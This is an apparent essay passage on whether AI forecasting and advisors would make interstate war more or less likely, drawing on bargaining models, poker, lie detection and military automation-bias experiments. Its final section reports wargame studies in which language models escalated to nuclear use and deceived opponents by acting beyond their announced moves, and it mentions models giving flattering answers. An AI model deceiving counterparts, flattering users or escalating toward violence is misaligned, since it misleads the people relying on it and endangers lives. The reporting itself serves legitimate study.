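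American officials made a similar mistake about Ukrainian resistance. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The US was reluctant to promise Ukraine full support partly because it doubted that Ukraine could resist effectively. A better forecast might have led the US to send more weapons earlier, which might have deterred Russia or prompted it to attack before the weapons arrived.

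### Why Ukraine held back

Ukrainian leaders also misjudged the coming invasion. In the final weeks, their intelligence services expected Russia to concentrate its forces in the eastern region of Donbas. At least one senior intelligence official refused to believe that Russia would attack until a few hours before it did. The United States had warned that Russia was likely to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, but only about 200 national guard soldiers were defending it when Russian forces landed. The brigade responsible for defending Kyiv was still leaving its base that morning.

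Many theories of war predict that a state facing an uncertain threat will prepare for the worst, for example by mobilizing or even attacking first. Ukraine did much less. Its exercises in November 2021 involved no more than 8,500 troops, and its leaders publicly played down the American warnings.

Ukraine was cautious partly because it did not know what kind of war Russia intended to fight. For years Russia had relied on disguised troops, local proxies and political subversion, and in late 2021 the Ukrainian government feared a coup or an assassination more than a full invasion. Mobilizing would have helped against an invasion but could have made subversion easier by damaging the economy and public confidence. Russia could then have delayed its attack for months while the damage grew. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that speaking openly about the danger would have cost Ukraine $7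 billion a month. A large mobilization might also have given Russia a pretext, as Georgia did in 2008 when it shelled the breakaway region of South Ossetia.

Ukraine also did not know how much help it would get. Western countries offered no security guarantees and disagreed among themselves about sanctions. A weaker state that may have to fight alone has good reason to avoid provoking a stronger one.

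Better information would not always make a government more cautious. If Ukraine had been certain that Russia would launch a full invasion and that the West would support Ukraine, it would probably have mobilized. Mobilizing would have left it better defended, and Russia might have responded by calling off the attack or launching it sooner. If the warning had been false, Ukraine would have borne the economic costs of mobilizing for nothing.

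### How far the lessons apply to AI

The satellite study is most relevant to AI systems that make preparations for an attack easier to see. Software that finds troop movements in satellite images could make surprise even harder, provided that the potential attacker knows about it. A government that uses AI to find a weakness in a rival's defences and keeps the discovery secret is more like the spy's employer, who is tempted to attack before the rival fixes the weakness. Satellites may also have nothing to photograph when an AI breakthrough happens inside a laboratory, whereas they can photograph a gathering army.

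*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, treats the satellite finding as weak evidence that better prediction could reduce war, but questions whether the effect would last, since rivals would look for new ways to hide. It predicts that, through its effect on private information alone, AI would make war less likely between a great power and a small one but change little between two great powers. The war in Ukraine fits the first prediction poorly, because Russia was the stronger country and had much better surveillance, yet badly misjudged its opponent.

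AI could have fixed some of RYAN's faults. A modern system could record how often each indicator appears in quiet months and warn analysts not to read too much into 11 of them. But it could not learn from past nuclear first strikes between superpowers, because there have been none. More data would not have corrected VRYAN's central assumption either. Even a more accurate rating of Soviet power would have been a poor guide to whether the United States meant to attack.

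In the Ukrainian case, the most useful forecast would have been one that convinced Moscow that Ukraine would resist. An AI system working from public evidence might have repeated the experts' error, since even American analysts with access to secret intelligence expected Kyiv to fall quickly. If Washington had published a more accurate forecast, Putin would have had reason to dismiss it as an attempt to deter him. A Russian system that reached the same conclusion would have been more likely to change his mind.

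## Would an AI that sees through bluffs end bluffing?

If an AI system could always tell when a government was bluffing, the government would have little reason to bluff. But the system would need access to the facts the bluff conceals, and good reasoning is a poor substitute for those facts. Even with better detection, governments would still have reasons other than bluffing to keep secrets.

The hopeful argument starts from the one-offer example in the first section, where a weak A will accept 0.4 of the prize, a strong A insists on 0.7, and B ignores any claim of strength. Suppose B now has an AI advisor that never mistakes a weak A for a strong one. A weak A that claims to be strong gets 0.4, the same as if it had told the truth, so it gains nothing by bluffing. B can then believe a strong A's claim, and there is no war.

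### When silence looks like weakness

It might be enough for the advisor to check the evidence that A chooses to show, without uncovering any secrets. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

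Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and A's share in a settlement equals whatever chance B thinks it has. If A stays silent regardless of its strength, B's average estimate is 0.65. An A with a chance of 0.7 or 0.8 can do better by opening its bases to inspectors. B then knows that a silent A has a chance of 0.5 or 0.6 and lowers its estimate to 0.55, so an A with a chance of 0.6 opens its bases too. Only an A with a chance of 0.5 stays silent, so B can infer A's chance from its silence.

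Each step depends on A gaining something by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that unravelling can fail when the other side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as B does in the one-offer example. Once B knows that A is strong, it offers 0.7, which is no more than A could expect from war. If proving its strength would reduce A's payoff by even 0.01, and B offers 0.4 when A stays silent, A does better to stay silent, reject the offer and fight.

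Ali and colleagues assume that the informed side never gains by revealing everything, and that the other side can answer any vague statement by assuming the least favourable case. They also assume that the secret information, such as strength, varies continuously. Under these conditions, the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

Unravelling also requires B to know that A has evidence to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests of a product are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Suppose A is equally likely to be weak or strong, and its weapons tests give a clear result 80% of the time. If A speaks only when it can prove its strength, B should still think there is a 17% chance that a silent A is strong. AI could make such evidence easier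 to check, but a government can avoid running a test whose result it might have to explain.

### Showing secrets on conditions

Sometimes one side cannot prove its strength without exposing something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which inspectors measuring a country's army would also discover its weak point.

Suppose A's weak point is in one of two places. B would gain 0.1 by attacking the right one and lose 0.15 by attacking the wrong one, so it will not attack on a guess. If a strong A lets the inspectors in, B offers it 0.7 but also learns where to attack, and A loses 0.2 in the attack, leaving it with 0.5. A strong A does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for 0.7. If B thinks A is unlikely to be strong, it makes the low offer, and a strong A goes to war even though it could have proved its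 strength.

Their solution is for each side to act through a computer program that the other side's program can examine. A's program would reveal its secrets only if B's program had committed to making an acceptable offer and not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, A's program would punish B. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get while the other was punishing it, including every such outcome in which nothing is wasted on war.

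The requirements are demanding, because disclosures must be impossible to fake and each side's commitments must be binding and readable by the other. Reading a program's code might also reveal the secret the program was meant to protect. One proposal is to put copies of both AI systems in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more than the other side has agreed to reveal. Even then, systems trained separately by different developers might not understand each other's commitments.

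According to the paper, neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities in 2023. Rivals that did have them could also solve commitment problems, so the theorem assumes far more than a good lie detector. It also shows only that peace is possible. Many deals could be stable, and the rivals might still disagree about which was fair.

### Why the best poker programs bluff

Poker shows the difference between reasoning well and seeing the other player's cards. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker, using a strategy that included bluffing.

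A very simple version of poker shows why. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and player A holds a card that only A has seen and that is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. A can bet another 100 chips, and player B must then match the bet or give up the pot. If A never bluffed, B would give up every time A bet, so a bluff would always win the 100 chips. If A bluffed with every losing card, B would match every bet and come out ahead. A's best strategy is to bet with all its winning cards and half its losing ones, and B's is to match half of A's bets.

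Neither player can improve on this by thinking harder. B knows that a third of A's bets are bluffs, but not whether any particular bet is one of them. Two governments with excellent AI advisors might also keep bluffing, but at better-chosen rates. Language models have already deceived their opponents in simulated nuclear crises. To end the bluffing, B's advisor would need to find out which card A holds, for example from an intercepted message or a spy.

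### Can software tell when an official is lying?

Poker players sometimes give themselves away through their faces or voices, and an AI lie detector would look for similar clues in a diplomat. In psychologists' experiments, people have done only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Software has beaten people in some experiments, but often does much worse on kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. The liars in such experiments are usually volunteers with little at stake.

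These results are weak evidence about experienced officials. Testing a system on real diplomacy would require knowing which past statements were lies, and governments may keep that secret for decades. The history of the polygraph, an older lie detector that records signs such as pulse and breathing, is discouraging. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow.

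A government can also send someone who believes the lie. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, denied that the United States was behind air raids on Cuba. The CIA had organized the raids, but Stevenson had accepted its cover story. Even a perfect detector of insincerity would not have flagged his statement.

If the detector deterred lies, its alarms would become less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that it correctly classifies 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones, and that 100 of every 1,000 official statements are lies. It catches 80 lies and raises 180 false alarms, so about 31% of its alarms are correct. If officials respond by lying only 20 times in 1,000, it catches 16 lies and raises 196 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of its alarms are correct. Leaders who noticed the change would have good reason to ignore the alarms, and lying would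 become worthwhile again, so bluffing would become rarer but would not disappear.

### A threat that is not yet true or false

A lie detector compares what people say with what they believe. But when a government threatens to fight, its leaders may not know whether they would carry out the threat. That may depend on a cabinet vote that has not happened yet, or on how the public reacts to the first casualties.

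In that case, an AI advisor would have to predict the government's decision better than the government could. *War Is in the Error Term* points out that scholars who blame wars on uncertainty face the same difficulty in predicting them. An advisor might still estimate a 60% chance that the cabinet would choose to fight. That estimate could be useful to B, but it would not expose a bluff.

A government that expects its rival to detect a bluff can also become more resolute instead of pretending to be. In another example from the first section, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and a less resolute A, which counts the harm from fighting as 0.3, settles for 0.3. Suppose A's leader publicly vows to accept no less than 0.5 and would lose 0.2 by breaking the vow. A now really prefers war to any share below 0.5. B learns this from its advisor and concedes 0.5, because it can expect only 0.3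 from war.

Accurate detection makes such a vow safer for A, because B will not mistake it for a bluff. But B's leader can make one too. If he has already vowed to give up no more than 0.4, and breaking his word would lower his payoff by 0.3, no division satisfies both sides. They could then fight even though each knew exactly how resolved the other was.

### Secrets that win battles

Armies have sometimes found ways to prove their strength without fighting. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union force at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and suspected another bluff. He asked to see the army. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the artillery, and Wilder surrendered.

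The political scientist David Lindsey (not Jon Lindsay) uses this story to ask why a strong side often chooses not to prove its strength when it could easily do so. He argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) that an enemy who does not know how you will attack may defend the wrong place.

Suppose A could attack along the coast, as everyone expects, or across a desert that only A knows its tanks can cross. An attack through the desert succeeds with probability 0.8 if B is guarding the coast and 0.4 if B is guarding the desert. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If A reveals the desert route, B will guard it, and a settlement that splits the savings from peace equally gives A 0.4. If A says nothing and B is equally likely to guard either route, A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. A therefore prefers to fight, even though it could prove its strength with no effort. The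 numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows Lindsey's model.

He applies the argument to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi commanders expected the Americans to attack Kuwait directly and suffer thousands of casualties, after which Washington would negotiate. American planners also expected about 10,000 dead and wounded from a direct attack. They chose instead to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert, where they expected three to five thousand casualties. The Americans could have told Iraq that the desert was passable and that satellite navigation, available in commercial receivers, made the route practical. This might have persuaded Iraq to bargain seriously, but it would have ruined the surprise.

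Weak states can also gain from seeming strong for reasons other than getting a better deal. In 1756 the French pretended to prepare an invasion of England, so the British kept an unnecessarily large fleet in the Channel and left Minorca, their island in the Mediterranean, poorly defended. France seized it, and Britain declared war. Lindsey argues that the British overestimate of French strength helped cause the war by making the attack on Minorca attractive.

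Satellite images of gathering troops would not necessarily reveal where they will attack. Lindsey cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the attacker concealed the direction or location. In Lindsey's model, the two sides fight only when one of them lacks information, so an AI advisor with access to the enemy's plans could prevent such a war. But these plans are among governments' most closely guarded secrets.

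States can create uncertainty even when they start with no secrets. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) analyse states that decide how heavily to arm before they bargain. Each state has reasons to keep the other unsure how heavily it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. If state B were certain that state A had armed, A could save money by not arming and still get a generous offer, so B has reason to doubt that A has armed.

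A forecasting system cannot remove this kind of uncertainty by studying A's habits, because A has a reason to be unpredictable, but seeing what A had built could remove it. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori's model ends in peace when states can reveal their forces perfectly.

### Who would pay to stay hidden?

The one-offer example shows when a government has the most to lose from a rival's AI. The table compares the outcomes when B can tell whether A is strong and when it can't. A strong A always gets 0.7, either by fighting or by accepting an offer.

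| Chance that A is strong | Can B tell? | Weak A gets | B's average | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.4 | 0.45 | 30% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0% |
| 0.7 | No | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0% |

When the chance that A is strong is 0.7, B's AI prevents no wars and only takes 0.3 from a weak A. A weak A would therefore give up as much as 0.3 to stay hidden, while B would give up at most 0.09 to find out, because it does not know in advance whether A is weak. When the chance that A is strong is 0.3, B's AI does prevent wars, and A loses nothing from this.

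So in this example, A has a reason to resist B's AI only when the AI would not prevent a war. But governments usually adopt secrecy measures long before a crisis, when they cannot know what a future rival will believe. Encryption and hidden bases that a government bought to protect itself in the 0.7 case would also block B's AI in the 0.3 case, where it could have prevented a war.

This secrecy can survive unravelling because strong governments hide too, to keep the advantage of surprise in battle. B has reason to suspect any government that goes to the trouble of hiding, but as long as strong governments do it, B cannot treat secrecy as proof of weakness, and weak governments can hide among them.

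### Making deals cheaper

AI might reduce the risk of war without exposing anyone's secrets. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that making international agreements easier is a more promising approach than providing better information about rivals. AI systems could monitor compliance, estimate who would gain or lose from a treaty, and propose payments to compensate the losers. Governments could then sign short agreements and renegotiate them often, which would make war less attractive by comparison.

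The one-offer example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that making and monitoring a deal costs each side 0.05, and B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is strong. To cover its share of the cost, a weak A now needs an offer of 0.45 and a strong A needs 0.75. The low offer is worth an average of 0.22 to B and the generous one only 0.20, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 70% risk of war. If AI cut the cost of the deal to zero, the generous offer would be worth 0.30 to B and the low offer 0.25. B would then make the generous offer, and the risk of war would vanish even though B had learned nothing new about A.

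Real savings would be smaller, and the essay gives reasons to doubt that governments would achieve them soon. International institutions are clumsy, and officials may have little personal reason to improve them. Rival governments might also each trust their own AI system and reject the other's findings. In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that a dictator may want a war to suppress opposition at home, and could benefit even if his country lost. Neither treaties that are easier to negotiate nor an accurate forecast of defeat would necessarily stop him.

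### What rivals would hide instead

AI would most clearly discourage bluffs about forces that outsiders can count and that a government can reveal without helping its enemy. If an AI advisor could verify how many working missiles a country had, the country would gain little by exaggerating the number. Governments would still have reasons to hide where they planned to attack, and they could replace empty threats with public vows that committed them to fight.

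States might also hide what they are building for the future. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that peace holds when rivals can see each other's military investments perfectly, because a state that tried to gain a large advantage would face a preventive attack. When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists. Much of an AI programme is harder to see than a missile base, so even if a government could no longer bluff about its missiles, its rivals might still be uncertain about its AI.

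## Can a better but imperfect forecast make war more likely?

Yes, a moderately accurate forecast can lead a cautious government to risk a harsher offer, and some of those offers end in war. The effect depends on what the government would have offered without the forecast, and on how often the forecast wrongly classifies a strong rival as weak.

### How a good forecast tempts a cautious government

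In the one-offer example, B makes the low offer of 0.4 if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below 0.6, and otherwise offers 0.7. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, gives the general formula for this threshold. The threshold equals the gap between a strong A's chance of winning and a weak A's, divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' combined losses from war. In this example, that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

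Suppose B is 70% sure that A is strong. Without a forecast, B offers 0.7 and there is no war. Now suppose B has an AI advisor that classifies A correctly 90% of the time, whether A is weak or strong. If the advisor classifies A as weak, B should lower its estimate that A is strong from 70% to about 21%, so it offers 0.4. If A is actually strong, it refuses and the two fight. This happens in 7% of cases, because A is strong 70% of the time and the advisor misclassifies a strong A 10% of the time.

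| Advisor's accuracy | Risk of war if B starts 70% sure that A is strong | Risk of war if B starts 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 62% | 27% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% | 30% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative. In the middle column, B ignores an advisor that is less than about 61% accurate. Just above that level, B begins to act on the advice, although the advice is still often wrong, and the risk of war jumps to about 27%. At 62% accuracy, B's average payoff rises only from 0.300 to 0.303, because what it saves when A is weak barely outweighs what it loses by fighting a strong A.

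If B starts only 30% sure that A is strong, it gambles on a low offer even without advice, so a forecast can only make it more careful. If the advisor is less than about 78% accurate, B makes the low offer whatever the forecast. At 90% accuracy, the forecast cuts the risk of war from 30% to 3%. If half of all crises were of each kind, the average risk of war would be 15% without an advisor, about 26% with a 70% accurate advisor and 10% with an 80% accurate one. As AI forecasts become more accurate, war could therefore become more common at first and then less common.

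The advisor's mistakes cause war here only when it rates a strong A as weak. An advisor that sometimes rated a weak A as strong, but never the reverse, would lead B to make some unnecessary concessions but would cause no wars. An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate the two mistakes.

An advisor that gives calibrated probabilities does not remove the danger either. Suppose it gives a 55% chance that A is strong, and A is strong in 55% of such cases. That is below the 60% threshold, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 55% risk of war.

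### Finding out how strong you are

Governments can also be unsure of their own strength. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) study a state that can use resources to learn its strength before bargaining, for example through a secret exercise or weapons test. They note that one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In their model, the rival can't see whether the state investigated or what it found.

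Suppose A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.45 to 0.75, with every value equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. An A that knows no more than this expects 0.5 from war, so B can offer exactly 0.5 and A will accept. But this offer also gives A the strongest possible reason to investigate. A is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost any news would settle its decision. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

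| Cost to A of learning its strength | How often A learns it | B's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | Always | 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.030 | 90% of the time | 0.52 | 40% |
| 0.037 | 86% of the time | 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.040 | Never | 0.50 | 0% |

When A can investigate its own strength at little cost, B expects A to know its strength and offers 0.55 to make a refusal less likely. At a cost of 0.03, an offer of 0.55 would give A too little reason to investigate. But if A never investigated, B would cut its offer to 0.5, and investigating would be worthwhile again. So A investigates most of the time, and B offers between 0.5 and 0.55. A knows its strength less often than when the cost is low, but it is enough more likely to refuse when it does know that refusals become more common overall.

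An AI system that made it slightly cheaper for a government to assess its own forces could therefore raise the risk of war from zero to its highest level. Further savings would lower the risk, but only to 33%, because B never finds out what A has learned.

The model works differently when uncertainty about A's strength is large compared with the costs of war. B may then make a low offer that A will reject unless it has investigated, so learning can prevent a war by showing A that it is weaker than it thought. The risk of war is still highest when learning is moderately costly, because B cannot tell whether A has investigated.

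New information about military strength is safer when both sides can see it. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's 2025 study of the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about how well cannons worked encouraged conflict, and later battlefield demonstrations reduced it by bringing states' beliefs into line. A state's secret AI assessment of its own army does not change its rival's beliefs in this way.

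### When information harms the side that has it

In the one-offer example, a better forecast never lowers B's average payoff, since B can always ignore it. But it could if the rival knows B has the forecast and changes its behaviour in response. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that information can have a negative value in such situations.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a competent AI whose only goal is to help can leave the person it helps worse off. In one of the paper's games, a defender can guess which of two equally likely facts is true or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without help the defender declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the truth, guessing becomes safe. The attacker expects the defender to guess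 and switches to a move that leaves the defender with a payoff of only 2.

In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove which.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
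| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Once the AI exists, it always proves a strong defender's strength, because doing so keeps the attacker away. The attacker therefore takes silence as proof that the defender is weak, as in the unravelling argument of the previous section, and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

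Mattsson and colleagues chose these payoffs to show that the harm is possible, so the games don't show how common it is. The harm also occurs only if the attacker knows that the AI is there. If the AI could commit in advance to staying silent, the defender would be as well off as without it. A government might struggle to make such a promise credible, because it would want to break the promise whenever its forces turned out to be strong.

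### When two AI advisors disagree

So far only one side has had an advisor. If both sides have advisors, conflicting estimates can leave no deal that both would accept. Russian and Ukrainian expectations might have ruled out a deal in this way in 2022.

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting. A deal that both sides prefer to war exists as long as A's advisor puts A's chance no more than 0.2, the combined loss from war, above the estimate from B's advisor. Two advisors that are each within 0.1 of the truth can't disagree by more than that. Advisors that err in the same direction can be much less accurate and still leave room for a deal. If A's advisor puts A's chance at 0.85 and B's puts it at 0.8, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.75 and 0.9 to war, although B gives up more than it would if the forecasts were accurate.

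Geoffrey Blainey similarly argued that wars happen when both sides expect so much from fighting that no deal can satisfy them, a situation known as mutual optimism. Political scientists disagree about whether it can cause a war between rational governments, because each government could treat the other's confidence as a reason to doubt its own.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this doubt with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can bet on who has the higher number, but only if both agree, and each must pay a small fee to bet. Alice might plan to bet with a 4 or more. But Bob would reason the same way, so a 4 can at best tie, and Alice should bet only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can now at best tie. Each would then bet only with a 6, but they would always tie and lose the fee, so they never bet.

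Under certain conditions, two rational governments can be proved never to fight out of mutual optimism. The proof assumes that war occurs only if both governments choose to stand firm, and that either can instead get a negotiated settlement on terms that don't depend on who backed down. It also assumes that they start from the same beliefs, so that they differ only because of private information. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news.

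Slantchev and Tarar reject the assumption that a government can always get a settlement, since it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. If B could stop any attack by making another offer, however poor, it would never concede anything, and a dissatisfied A would be stuck with less than it could get by fighting. They argue that mutual optimism does produce war in the ordinary one-offer game, because war happens there only when B is confident enough to make the low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it.

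Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this example. Once A refuses, B knows that A is strong and would offer 0.7, but the game doesn't allow a second offer. By their definition, B is no longer optimistic when the war begins. Slantchev and Tarar accept this when A has only two possible strengths, but show that B can remain optimistic when A has three. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and B considers these 37%, 33% and 30% likely. B makes the lowest offer. If A refuses, B raises its estimate of the chance that A is the strongest type to 47%. Even if B could make a second offer, it would not offer enough to satisfy that type.

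Slantchev and Tarar's argument fits real crises better, because an attacker doesn't need its victim's consent. In later work, Fey and Ramsay also analysed wars that either side can start alone, and they still doubted that mutual optimism explains them. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they argue that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

### Perfect information on one side only

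In one such model, giving one government better information can cause the other to attack. Fey and Ramsay (2019) report in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* that if both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information must lead to war, even if they would otherwise have stayed at peace.

One of their examples helps explain why. Each of two countries is equally likely to have poison gas, only gas masks, or neither. A country with gas has a 90% chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one with masks. In every other pairing, each side has a 50% chance of winning. Peace gives each side half the prize. Suppose each side loses 0.05 of the prize's value by going to war, whether it wins or not.

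A country with masks that knows nothing about its rival expects to win about 57% of the time, so war is worth about 0.52 to it, slightly more than peace. But any country that has gas will attack, so a rival that holds back must have no gas. The odds are then even, and the country with masks holds back too.

Now suppose the rival gets an AI advisor that tells it exactly what it faces, and both countries know this. A rival with gas would learn that the other country has masks and would not attack, because it would probably lose. The country with masks can therefore no longer infer from the rival's restraint that the rival has no gas. It again expects to win 57% of the time, so it attacks, even if the rival also has only masks and the two are evenly matched.

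The result depends on the settlement being fixed at an even split. If the informed rival could offer about 0.02 more, both sides would prefer the new settlement to war. The danger is therefore greatest when leaders cannot easily adjust the terms of peace, perhaps because neither side wants to look as if it is giving way.

### Would the same AI on both sides help?

If both governments used the same AI model, they might come closer to the common starting beliefs that Fey and Ramsay's 2007 result requires. With the same model and public data, any remaining disagreement would have to come from what each side had added, such as secret reports about its own army. B would then have good reason to take A's confidence seriously, even without seeing A's reports. If their models instead made different assumptions about how well drones perform against tanks, A could be confident without knowing any secret,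 so its confidence would give B little reason to reconsider. A shared model would make agreement easier, but it wouldn't guarantee peace, because either side can start a war alone.

Sharing an advisor would also remove some of the advantage of having one. Mattsson and colleagues describe two players who each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they choose the same place, even if it is the wrong one. If only one player knows where the treasure is, that player gets three-quarters of its value on average, but if both know, each gets half. A government that expected to learn more than its rival would therefore have a reason to refuse a shared advisor.

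Two governments that use the same model could also make the same mistake. A shared mistake about who would win might only produce an unfair peace, as in the earlier example, but a shared mistake about the value of striking first could be much worse. A stable deal is possible when the first-strike advantage is small but not when it is large, as the first section explained. If the model's forecasts led both governments to mistake a small advantage for a large one, they would agree with each other, but neither would see any deal that it could trust the other to keep.

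Agreement between two models would not show that their estimate was right, since both could have copied the same prediction-market price. If both governments used the same model and it tended to give users flattering answers, their estimates could move further apart, because each would get a forecast that it was likely to win.

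## Would leaders act on what AI advisors tell them?

Leaders would sometimes act on AI advice, but good advice would not always make them more cautious. In one experiment, future army officers rarely followed wrong advice from an AI system, but language models that played national leaders in simulated crises often escalated. Accurate advice may also fail to restrain a leader who would gain personally from a war.

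The bargaining examples so far assume that B's leader wants what is best for B and raises the offer after learning that A is strong. Jon Lindsay considers the rational foundations of such models "suspect in practice" because real decisions come from messy organizations and usually involve more than two states.

### Do officers trust AI too much?

Officers may trust machines too much and follow an AI system's bad advice (automation bias), or trust them too little and reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) noted that relatively few researchers had studied how AI affects military decisions.

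*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed that the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

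Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but that description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but their experiment cannot prove it. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests it includes people who had already answered correctly and so had no reason to switch.

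Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

People may rely on AI more when they cannot easily judge for themselves, and a leader deciding whether to threaten war has no simple way to check a forecast. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people relied more on algorithms, relative to other people's opinions, as tasks became harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that leaders are especially likely to miscalculate when they face a flood of AI-generated data and have little time to decide. This is plausible,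 but the paper does not test it.

Better AI could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people follow more bad advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 20% of cases and officers catch half of its mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 10% of cases. If a better advisor is wrong in 4% of cases and the officers stop checking, they act on bad advice in 4%. The better advisor still helps, unless an enemy learns how to cause the mistakes that officers no longer check for.

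### What do language models choose in a crisis?

If leaders do follow AI advice, it may not be cautious. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results for 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1.

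In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

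At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, but two of them happened because an accident escalated a lesser action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, its actions went further than its announcements 60–70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust.

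The models' predictions were often good in games without a deadline. On a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Deadlines led to some serious mistakes. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an attack with conventional forces only, citing GPT-5.2's record of making threats and then holding back. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

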